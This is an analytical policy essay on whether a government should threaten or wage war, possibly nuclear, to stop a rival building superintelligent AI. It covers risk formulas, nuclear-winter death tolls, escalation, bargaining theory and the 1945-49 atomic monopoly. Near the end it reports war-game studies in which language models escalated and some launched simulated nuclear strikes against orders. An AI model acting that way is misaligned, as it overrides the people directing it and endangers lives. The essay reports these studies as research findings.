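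Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary widely. CNN reported that forecasters who worked with a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* showed "wide divergence" on the question, and that the commission called its own figures for AI theoretical because no malicious use of AI has yet done harm on a global scale. Yudkowsky thinks that building ASI under present conditions would obviously kill everyone. People who work full time on these dangers also tend to give high estimates, but people who thought the danger was tiny would probably have chosen other careers.

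The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) traces such disagreements to three views of AI. The first is that AI is overhyped and will disappoint. The second is that it is a powerful but manageable technology, comparable to electricity. The third is that current systems are the forerunners of autonomous ones that humans may fail to control. Evidence about current systems does not easily settle which view is right, because the views differ mainly over how AI will develop.

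If w × W is 0.06, war is ruled out at the 2023 survey median of 5 percent for c, whatever the chance of success, s. For someone as worried as Yudkowsky, with c at 0.9 or more, a 7 percent chance of success is enough. A government could also give weight to both views. If it thought the survey median was 90 percent likely to be right and the 0.9 estimate 10 percent likely, its c would be 0.135, and s would have to be above 44 percent. A government with even a modest suspicion that the pessimists are right could therefore consider war, but only if it was confident its attacks would work.

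### How many people a nuclear war would kill

A W of 0.3 would correspond to about 2.5 billion deaths, if the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people on Earth and only deaths among people now alive count. Some published estimates of the war's death toll are much lower and some much higher. According to the outline of his Stanford lecture in CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon thinks that nuclear explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions, roughly ten times as many as fallout would. He thinks the collapse of farming and society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, approaching the whole population of the planet. Other calculations, reported by the Ukrainian news site Focus, put deaths from famine after a full-scale war at up to five billion, which would make W about 0.6.

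The famine would come from smoke. Burning cities can produce firestorms, whose hot air carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and block sunlight around the world. The ground cools, rainfall changes and harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

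Scientists broadly agree on that sequence but disagree about how much soot would rise that high. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, sets out scenarios with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It gives no death toll for any of them because the committee found too much uncertainty at every step, from what would burn in a modern city to how people would behave when food ran short. The committee did not consider fallout. It noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than countries now have, and that a country at war would probably use about half of its arsenal.

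Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting their mission, though he grants that many of the uncertainties they stress are real. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027. If the university scientists are right, a country that launched a large nuclear attack could starve even if its enemy never fired back. Norland would presumably begin with conventional weapons, but the risk of starvation is one more reason for it to fear losing control of the war.

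The evidence suggests that humanity would probably survive the war, but survival is not assured. Five billion deaths would leave more than three billion people alive. Food exporters in the southern hemisphere, such as Argentina and Australia, lie far from the likely targets and would have a better chance than most of feeding themselves. If little soot reached the stratosphere, many more people would live. The Lancet commission says nuclear war has "extinction potential" but judges the likelihood low, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The survivors would also face a broken economy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *White Paper* (2026) warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water and power systems and sharply raise food prices far from any explosion.

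The weight given to survival depends on whose lives are counted. If people who might have been born later count too, extinction is vastly worse than 8.2 billion deaths, and a war from which humanity recovers might have a W of 0.01 or less. The right-hand side of the test then falls to 0.002. A government could justify war with c at 0.1 and s at 0.05, even though few people would accept a risk of nuclear war at those figures.

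Haldar objects to this kind of reasoning because a billion deaths today would hardly count next to the 10^58 possible future minds estimated in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This is a real weakness, since someone who makes W small enough can justify almost any war. But the argument for fighting does not depend on counting future generations. If W is 0.6 and w is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.12, and a government with c at 0.9 and s at 0.3 would still pass.

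### How one strike could lead to general war

Suppose Norland wants to destroy a few data centres in Sudria and then stop. The largest ones are far inland, so Norland has to jam or destroy radars and missile batteries along the way. Sudria's commanders see their air defences failing. They cannot tell whether the next wave is heading for a data centre or for their nuclear missiles, and the same radars and command posts may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If they conclude that Norland is trying to disarm them, they have a reason to use their weapons before they lose them. Scher and colleagues would have the attacker publish a statement that its aims are limited. That might help, but a country planning to disarm Sudria would publish the same statement.

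Sabotage by cyberattack avoids some of this danger, and Stokes thinks it might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But an operation mild enough for Sudria to overlook is unlikely to stop Sudria's programme for long.

Even if Sudria understands exactly what Norland is doing, it will probably hit back. VICE pointed out that the Pentagon shot down a Chinese balloon over the United States, and said it was hard to imagine a mild American response to the bombing of a data centre in San Antonio. Sudria might destroy Norland's data centres in return, which would at least be proportionate, or attack the bases the aircraft came from. Norland would then have to decide whether to continue.

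In many limited wars, both sides can stop because what they are fighting over is worth less to them than their own cities. That restraint is weaker here. Norland has told the world that ASI would kill everyone, so by its own account it gains little by stopping while Sudria can still build it. Sudria's leaders may believe that whoever wins the race will dominate everyone else, in which case they are fighting for their independence.

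Ferguson recounts that Henry Kissinger identified a related problem in 1957. Kissinger saw that threatening all-out nuclear war carried such a high risk of Armageddon that the threat was not credible. The United States moved towards "flexible response", which gave it smaller options. A conventional strike on a data centre is also a smaller option, so the threat of one is easier to believe. But a government is also more likely to carry out the strike, in the hope that it can control what happens next.

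Accidents add to the danger. Common Dreams reported that the Lancet commission counted 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010. An officer who sees a false warning of incoming missiles has good reason to doubt it in peacetime, but much less an hour after a real air raid.

Still, fighting that involves a nuclear power often stays limited. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025, but neither conflict grew into a larger war. The following month, Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. For a single strike on a data centre, w could therefore be well below 0.2. But none of those attackers was trying to make the other side permanently give up a technology it considered decisive for its future. Imposing a halt would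 take a campaign of strikes, with threats of more, and there is no good precedent for estimating w in that case.

### Whether war would speed up AI and weapons research

War can also speed up the work that the attacker wants to stop. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. Few governments would have paid for that effort in peacetime. Fear of a German bomb drove it, but the work continued even after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

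The same war led Britain and the United States to develop biological weapons, partly because they feared that their enemies had them. Britain tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island in 1942, and the American army opened a research centre the following year. A war against biological weapons programmes would spread the same kind of fear.

After an attack, Sudria would probably move its surviving AI researchers into secret military sites, and its generals would have little patience for safety tests that took months. Norland would also have trouble keeping to its own halt. Its commanders would want better AI for missile defence, cyber operations and finding targets, and they could truthfully say that it would save their soldiers' lives. To maintain the halt, the government would have to refuse them, perhaps while losing a war it had entered to stop advanced AI.

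But there are reasons to expect war to slow the largest training runs. Governments at war want quick results. In 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, largely because it expected the bomb to come too late. Frontier AI also needs the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of them, and a war between great powers could easily cut off the supply. Ferguson notes that AI companies may need markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years, and investors would be unlikely to provide it under bombardment. War might well slow the race to ASI while speeding up military uses of AI and research on other weapons.

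If a failed attack did speed the race, the basic test would overstate the case for war, because it assumes that a failed attack leaves c unchanged. Suppose c is 0.5 and s is 0.3. The test favours fighting, because the expected reduction in harm, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, exceeds the war's own expected harm of 0.06. But if a failed war drove the survivors into a hurried, secret race and raised c to 0.7, the expected harm with fighting would be (1 − 0.3) × 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 without fighting.

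## Whether readiness for war makes an agreement more likely

Many people who want governments to prepare for war hope never to fight one. They expect Sudria to negotiate more seriously once it knows that Norland can attack, and they think a threat backed by real forces could persuade it to sign when arguments alone would not. But if Sudria's analysts conclude that a war would do Norland more harm than good, they will probably treat the threat as a bluff.

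### What a threat adds to a negotiation

War destroys things that both sides value, so both should nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a standard work in political science, Fearon starts from this puzzle and asks what stops governments from finding such a settlement.

His model is easiest to follow with numbers. Score every outcome of the dispute over AI from 0 (everything Sudria wants) to 100 (everything Norland wants). Each country has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 20 points. Norland can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so it prefers any settlement above 30. Sudria, by the same reasoning, prefers any settlement below 70. In general, the settlements that both prefer to war run from

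p − N to p + S,

where p is Norland's percentage chance of winning, and N and S are the costs of war to Norland and Sudria.

Suppose that if the talks collapsed, the race would leave Norland with an outcome worth 35. An unprepared Norland would not fight, because war would be worth only 30 to it, so Sudria can safely refuse a halt. If preparation raises Norland's chance of winning to 60 percent, war becomes worth 40 to Norland. Its threat to fight is now believable, and Sudria has a reason to offer a deal worth at least that much to Norland. This change in Sudria's incentives is the best theoretical argument for preparing.

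Readiness can get Norland better terms and still make an agreement harder to reach. If preparation also cuts Norland's losses from war from 20 points to 10, war is worth 50 to Norland, and the range of settlements both sides would accept narrows to 50 to 80. Fearon thinks a narrow range makes war more likely when an issue is hard to divide or when the sides misjudge each other.

Supporters also argue that a clear warning prevents mistakes. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks governments to make every effort to show that they would use force, so that nobody provokes it by miscalculating. However, a sincere warning can still fail. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to send its troops across the 38th parallel into North Korea. American officials thought he was bluffing and sent the troops, and China entered the war.

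Thomas Schelling, the American economist who drew the distinction between deterrence and compellence, stressed that a threat needs an assurance. A gunman who looks likely to shoot anyway gives his victim no reason to hand over the wallet. Sudria must believe that Norland will attack if Sudria refuses a halt and leave it alone if it accepts. The second belief may be harder to create, because Norland would have to show that it had stopped its own programme and would not come back with further demands. The forces that make Norland's threat believable also make this assurance harder to believe.

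### Why the two sides might miss a deal

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments fight when a better settlement exists, and a third that he finds weaker.

The first is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own strength and willingness to fight, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on the Russian forces and a good plan. It couldn't use either to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a claim of strength, and explaining the plan would have helped them defeat it.

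Norland would have the same difficulty. Its most persuasive evidence would be a list of Sudria's hidden data centres and an explanation of how Norland could destroy them, but Sudria would move the chips as soon as it saw the list. Visible preparations, such as moving bombers to forward bases, reveal less but are also less persuasive, because Sudria cannot tell whether Norland knows where to send the bombers.

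Commitment problems are the second reason, and a race to ASI could produce a severe one. Suppose control of everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, and each year counts 10 percent less than the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. Norland has an even chance of winning a war today, so war is worth 5 to it, minus the damage it would suffer. Next year Sudria will have ASI and could win almost any war. Sudria can offer Norland everything for this year, which is worth 1, but Norland can't believe any promise about later years, because by then Sudria could take whatever it wanted. By Fearon's logic, Norland should attack now unless the damage would exceed about 4, or 40 percent of the value of permanent control.

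A nuclear war could easily do more harm than a dominant Sudria would, so fear of Sudria's dominance might not justify one. Still, the pressure to attack early is real. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to ASI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the run-up to ASI, mostly because of commitment problems.

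A halt could remove this pressure. Fearon notes that a rising state may escape attack by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength, and Sudria could do so by surrendering chips under inspection. But Sudria would then be weaker when Norland made its next demand. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. If Norland wants Sudria to accept a halt, it has to give something up as well.

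Preparation can make the commitment problem worse if the plan depends on surprise. Suppose Norland would win 75 percent of the time if it struck first and 25 percent if Sudria did. The 50-point gap is larger than the 40 points the two countries would together lose by fighting, so no settlement would be safe, because at least one side would always gain from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that such extreme cases happen. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought striking first was very important, he finds none who reasoned this way. He thinks the advantage of surprise mostly makes other causes of war worse.

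The third reason is that some stakes cannot be divided. An ASI either exists or doesn't, but governments can still negotiate over a halt's compute limit, start date and duration, and over what the losing side receives in return. Fearon also suggests that states could settle an indivisible dispute at random, for instance by drawing lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. A lottery would give each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction, but nobody could make the loser honour the result.

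### How often threats have worked

The best-known data on threats of this kind come from *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), which covers 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Sechser counted a threat as successful only if the target fully complied with the main demands and the challenger did not have to take what it wanted by force.

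| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| With a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons, target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |

The difference a show of force makes is a reason to prepare, because a government cannot mobilise forces it doesn't have. But governments may mobilise mainly when they care most about the outcome, in which case the target could be yielding to their determination rather than to the troops. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford study, draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to cover every compellent mobilisation and verbal threat by an American president since 1970. Its results also call into question the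 theory that costly signals make threats work.

Military superiority did not help challengers in Sechser's data, and may even have hurt them. He suggests that a target has more reason to resist a powerful challenger because giving in invites further demands. Selection is another possible explanation, since states decide whether to enter a crisis partly by looking at the balance of forces, and those that defy a much stronger opponent therefore tend to be unusually determined. Sechser's comparisons do not correct for this, and he warns against interpreting them as causal. *Standoffs*, a later chapter by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines more than 200 threats and also finds that nuclear states are no better at compelling others, even with nuclear superiority.

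Threats to use nuclear weapons are rarer still. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count only ten compellent nuclear threats since 1945 and judge three of them plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They think a nuclear advantage helps most when the threat is a surprise, because the target did not account for it when deciding to stand firm. Open preparation gives up that surprise. Sudria would consider Norland's forces before deciding whether to continue, and if it continued anyway, it would learn little from a further threat.

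Preparation could also produce an agreement without an explicit threat. Sudria might look at Norland's forces and quietly agree to a halt before Norland had demanded anything. A dataset of explicit threats would not record this, so it is very hard to check.

The success rate of demands for a halt is hard to predict. Major powers threatened one another in only 20 of the 242 pairings of challenger and target in Sechser's data, and asking a nuclear power to abandon a technology it considers decisive is harsher than most demands. The 41 percent figure is therefore probably too high. Deterrence seems to succeed somewhat more often. Sechser cites studies that put the success rate of threats made to protect another country at 50 to 59 percent, though he calls the comparison tentative. This is a reason to set the limit above any existing system, so that the threat only has to deter.

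If Sudria refuses, Norland must either go to war or back down publicly, and if it backs down, its next warning will have little credibility.

### Would frightened governments need the threat?

A government that would risk nuclear war over AI must think that ASI is likely to be catastrophic. If the leaders of both Norland and Sudria thought so, they would want a halt and could sign a treaty. If neither government feared ASI, Norland would have no reason to go to war, and Sudria would not believe its threats. Readiness for war seems useful only when one government fears ASI and the other doesn't, or when both fear it but do not trust each other.

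Katzke and Futerman give the most careful version of this objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They start from two assumptions made by people who want America to race: that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea, because a rival might attack before the project was finished, or the developers might lose control of a system stronger than any army. If the developers kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democracy.

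If so, each state would prefer that nobody built ASI, and would build it only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is better when

10q > 2q + (1 − q),

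which is true whenever q is above one in nine. A state needs only a little trust to cooperate, and inspections could be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that once leaders share this understanding, they would hardly need to enforce a treaty, because the prospect of conflict might be enforcement enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at only 2. A government that thinks it can control ASI might value it at 12, and would then do better to race whatever the other side did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Trump's remark that whoever wins the race will "win, period" suggests that some leaders see AI this way. A threat of attack could change their choice. If it lowers the value of racing alone from 12 to 7, holding back is better whenever q is above one in four. If Sudria doubts the threat and lowers the value only to 11, it still races.

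Even a government that fears losing control of ASI might build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that cut the second figure to 5 percent would reverse the decision. Preparing for war might also reverse it, but only if the United States believed this would lower the chance of China building ASI by as much.

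Katzke and Futerman's argument still relies partly on force, since one of their reasons not to race is that a rival may attack. But the major powers already have missiles and cyber units that could threaten a data centre, so the argument gives little reason to build new forces for that purpose. Fearon goes further and thinks it far-fetched that two states whose only problem is trust would fail to solve it by talking. If he is right, a race that continues through years of talks suggests that at least one government doesn't share the fear.

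Supporters of enforcement reply that one unconvinced government is enough to make force necessary. The coalition described in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could probably deal with Estmark or Velay. But in an imposed halt, the unconvinced government is Sudria. No such coalition surrounds it, and its leaders may doubt Norland's motives.

Norland could best show that it was sincere by stopping its own programme first and letting foreign inspectors check, because a government that only wanted to win would not do this. Norland would risk losing its lead if Sudria didn't follow. But a government that refuses to take that risk will have trouble convincing anyone that it would accept a nuclear war.

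### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical precedent for seeking a halt from a position of strength is the four years after the Second World War, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. During that time it proposed international control of the bomb and was strong enough to threaten the Soviet Union.

Henry A. Kissinger's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), written with the political scientist Graham Allison, describes the American plan to make a UN authority the only owner of atomic weapons. The United States would share its nuclear secrets and hand over its bombs, and no country could build bombs of its own. President Harry Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN in June 1946.

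Baruch added a demand that violators face certain punishment and that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. He thought a treaty without penalties would be worthless. But the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the UN and saw the clause as permission for a war against it. Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared the original plan, thought the clause added nothing useful and would almost certainly prevent the Soviets from accepting the plan.

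The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan and proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) mentions the Soviet refusal of strict monitoring and sanctions as a warning for those who want similar controls on new weapons today.

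American strength was obvious throughout the talks. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, while negotiations were under way, but this didn't bring the Soviet Union closer to signing. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, mainly because of the American monopoly.

However, the United States never told the Soviet Union to accept inspections or face war. After the Soviet rejection, the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the countries that favoured international control to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined them and let inspectors in. He hoped the Soviet government would give way, but by 1948 he doubted it, and wrote in a private letter that war would be worthwhile even though the Soviet army might first overrun western Europe. He later admitted in a BBC interview that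 nobody can make such a threat without being prepared for the other side to call the bluff.

American leaders had several reasons to refuse. They had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and roughly fifty two years later, and most of their wartime army had gone home. In 1949 a military committee studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. There also seemed to be time, because in 1948 intelligence analysts considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Many officials also thought it wrong to start such a war, and Truman said publicly in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

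The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years ahead of that estimate. No agreement on international control followed. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of weapons, and they negotiated serious limits only after each could destroy the other.

Henry A. Kissinger and Allison conclude that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. If that pattern holds, any halt is unlikely, with or without threats. Russell's supporters could fairly answer that nobody tried his policy. But the episode does show that a large military advantage without an explicit demand failed to produce a treaty and gave the weaker side a reason to hurry. It also suggests that a frightened government may look at its actual forces and find that it cannot make the threat.

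A government that accepted the case against ASI would have more reason to stop developing it than Stalin had to stop developing the atomic bomb in 1946. The bomb endangered his enemies and protected him, while an uncontrollable ASI would also endanger its builder. A government that doesn't accept that case is in a position close to Stalin's.

### Whether a signed agreement would hold

Some sceptics think a signature would be worth little even if Norland obtained one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours international rules on AI because it means to break them. They say American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.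 They add that China is behind in important areas, so a pause would help it catch up.

Dodge and Hochberg support these claims about Chinese intentions mainly with China's record on trade agreements. Their second point could even encourage negotiators, because a country that is behind and expects to lose the race has a strong reason to accept a real halt. In that case, the American government may be the one that needs persuading, and its own preparations for war would not persuade it.

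Countries could still cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it violated the BWC on a large scale after signing it. Trager thinks the treaty was still worth having, because it probably reduced the effect of biological weapons on world affairs and because scientists could no longer admit to working on them. This is less reassuring for ASI, where a single successful violation might be fatal. Trager also recommends security guarantees for countries that give up a dangerous technology, as in the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Such a guarantee would give Sudria some of the assurance that a threat alone cannot.

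Readiness to use force could discourage cheating once an agreement exists, if somebody can detect the cheating. Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that anyone can. In a section that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, they call meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same AI system can do legal work and, hours later, help with a cyberattack. Katzke and Futerman disagree, at least for ASI, because they expect it to need enormous data centres that satellites can see. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, war is no better a solution than a treaty. Inspectors inside a data centre could not tell what its owners were training, and Norland's generals, who would have to choose which buildings to bomb, would know even less from outside.

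## How preparation changes the incentive to race

Sudria has to keep deciding whether to continue its programme while inspections are being negotiated, and Norland's preparations for war can affect that decision long before there is a treaty or an attack. A greater risk of attack should discourage Sudria from racing to ASI, but a country that feels threatened may also want ASI more.

### When racing pays

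Suppose Sudria can either race or hold back. Let q be the chance that force stops its programme, p the chance that it wins the race if nobody stops it, V the value of winning, L the loss it suffers if attacked, and H the value of holding back. If losing the race is worth nothing, Sudria does better to race when

(1 − q)pV − qL > H.

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose p = 0.5, V = 100, L = 60 and H = 10. Racing is worth 50 − 110q, which is more than H as long as q is below about 0.36. To stop the race, Norland would have to convince Sudria that Norland had more than about a 36% chance of stopping the programme.

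Now suppose that Sudria's leaders conclude from Norland's new bombers that Norland wants to dominate them. If Sudria held back, it would face a hostile power's next demand without ASI, so H falls from 10 to −10. Racing is now the better choice as long as q is below about 0.55.

| Value of holding back (H) | Racing pays while q is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| −10 | 0.55 |

If preparation raises q from 0.2 to 0.45, Sudria stops racing if H stays at 10 but keeps racing if preparation also lowers H to −10. In the latter case, it expects 0.5 from racing (50 − 49.5) and −10 from holding back. With these figures, each one-point fall in H offsets about 0.9 percentage points of any increase in q.

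Sudria acts on its own estimate of q, so preparations that Norland keeps completely secret can't discourage Sudria from racing, though they might help Norland win a war. Preparations that Sudria can see may change both q and H, but Norland can be confident of controlling only q.

### Why preparation can look like a bid for dominance

The security dilemma is especially severe when other states cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. The forces needed to impose a halt are hard to tell from those needed to subdue a country. Norland would want aircraft that can get past Sudria's air defences, access to its computer networks and detailed knowledge of its infrastructure. It would probably also want missile defences,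 in case Sudria retaliated. With these, Norland could strike first and shoot down much of the response, so it would look dangerous whatever it said about AI.

Fearon gives a reason why H might not fall very far. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that even AGI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another. The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at once with an untested plan, while the defender could use decoys and move its weapons at random. Perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because the defender could deliver bombs by other routes. If Fearon is right, Sudria can hold back and still be safe from invasion, provided it looks after its nuclear forces.

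Winning the race would also be worth less. If V is 40 instead of 100 and H stays at 10, racing is worthwhile only while q is below 0.125, so a modest threat would be enough to deter it. But Fearon's argument also weakens the case for making the threat. He thinks it gives states less reason to adopt extreme measures out of fear that a rival will get AGI first.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in another chapter that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than what it can really do. Norland's publicity could influence those beliefs. Telling the world that nobody can control ASI would give Sudria a reason to value winning less, but warning that whoever has ASI will rule everyone else would make winning look more valuable.

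### How a threatened state might speed up

A state that expects an attack will want to bury its data centres or spread the work over several sites. If this succeeds, q falls and racing becomes attractive again. Norland also can no longer see what Sudria is doing and may assume the worst, even if Sudria has slowed down.

Hiding a data centre is slow and expensive, though. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, estimates that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Sudria would have less money for chips, and the site might be too small by the time it opened. Preparation could therefore slow the race while making it more secret, at least for the largest training runs.

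Haste is more worrying, because preparation takes time and Sudria can see it happening. Suppose Norland has a 10 percent chance of stopping Sudria's programme today and will have a 50 percent chance in three years. With H at 10, racing is worth 39 to Sudria today but would be worth −5 once Norland was ready. If Sudria thinks it can finish in two years, it has a strong reason to hurry. It might skip safety tests to finish in time, which would increase the danger that Norland wanted to prevent.

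Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, however, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which governments are unsure what their rivals have built, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. But a threatened Sudria would race in secret, so its race would be hasty, as Brundage fears, and would lack the transparency that Kreps's argument requires.

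Preparation also increases military demand for AI well before any fighting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships that American defence contractors have already formed with leading AI companies. The Pentagon is using AI to sort information for commanders, under a strategy that also covers nuclear command and control. Once a war plan depends on such systems, the armed forces have a strong reason to ask for an exemption from any halt, and Sudria's armed forces would ask for the same.

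Relying on AI in a crisis risks escalation. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 war-game experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the leaders of rival countries. Their options ranged from messages and trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences of each move. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. More capable reasoning did not remove the problem. These models are now old, and the simulated leaders faced no real losses, so the experiments do not show how a government would behave. They are still a good reason to keep language models out of decisions about whether an incoming raid is aimed at a data centre or a missile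 base.

Finally, Sudria may suspect that Norland will keep developing AI after the war, and research on preventive attack gives it some grounds. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which competition over AGI might lead to war. It concludes that war is unlikely overall, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A government under attack would struggle to tell an honest attempt to impose a halt from an attempt to preserve a monopoly, because both begin with strikes on its data centres.

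### What the enforcer would have to give up

The leading developers of advanced AI are American. If the aim of the war were to stop whoever was closest to ASI, the obvious target would be the United States. An American war against China would attack China over work that American companies had already taken further. The US government could not expect anyone to accept such a war as enforcing a halt unless it had stopped its own companies first.

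The United States would have to set a limit in law, apply it to its own companies and let others check compliance. A promise to stop after China stopped would not be enough. Voluntary pauses would help very little, since companies could resume work at any time. An executive order would be only slightly better, because the next president could cancel it.

The limit would also have to apply to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If the US government closed commercial projects and moved their staff into a classified one, the race would continue with less public oversight, and China would be right to feel cheated. Systems above the limit that companies had already trained would need to be locked away or destroyed, because engineers could use them to speed up research on the next generation.

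Chips are a harder problem, because more chips mean a shorter breakout time. If the United States kept a much larger stock than China, China could reasonably fear that the United States would restart AI development and finish before anyone responded. The United States would have to put its extra chips under joint control or accept a cap on its stock.

Inspectors would also learn a lot about American companies and weapons. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are so closely combined that monitoring would expose both economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. This could ease suspicion about military activity, but it would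 not be a halt because commercial development could continue.

If China carried on during a US pause, it might close the gap in six months, the time Scher and colleagues estimate. The United States could limit the loss by pausing for three months, inviting inspectors, and renewing the pause only if China joined.

Restraint could help deterrence as much as a large military build-up. In the racing model, if restraint raised the value of holding back from 10 to 30, the chance of a successful attack needed to deter Sudria would fall from 36 to 18 percent. American policy, which aims to keep American laboratories ahead, is currently moving away from restraint.

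### Why shared fear may not stop a race

Abraham and colleagues' model explains why both governments might not stop racing without threats or gestures of restraint, even if they believed that racing might kill everyone.

Each of two countries chooses between cautious and accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and other disasters. Let x be the chance that a cautious country still wins against one that accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, when

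(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

For example, let A be 100, B 20 and x 0.3, so the left-hand side is 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and receive 50 each, although each would have received 60 if both had been cautious. If c is 30, neither country gains by accelerating while its rival is cautious. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better to accelerate too, receiving 30 instead of 14, because the danger is present either way. This is a coordination game, in which each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

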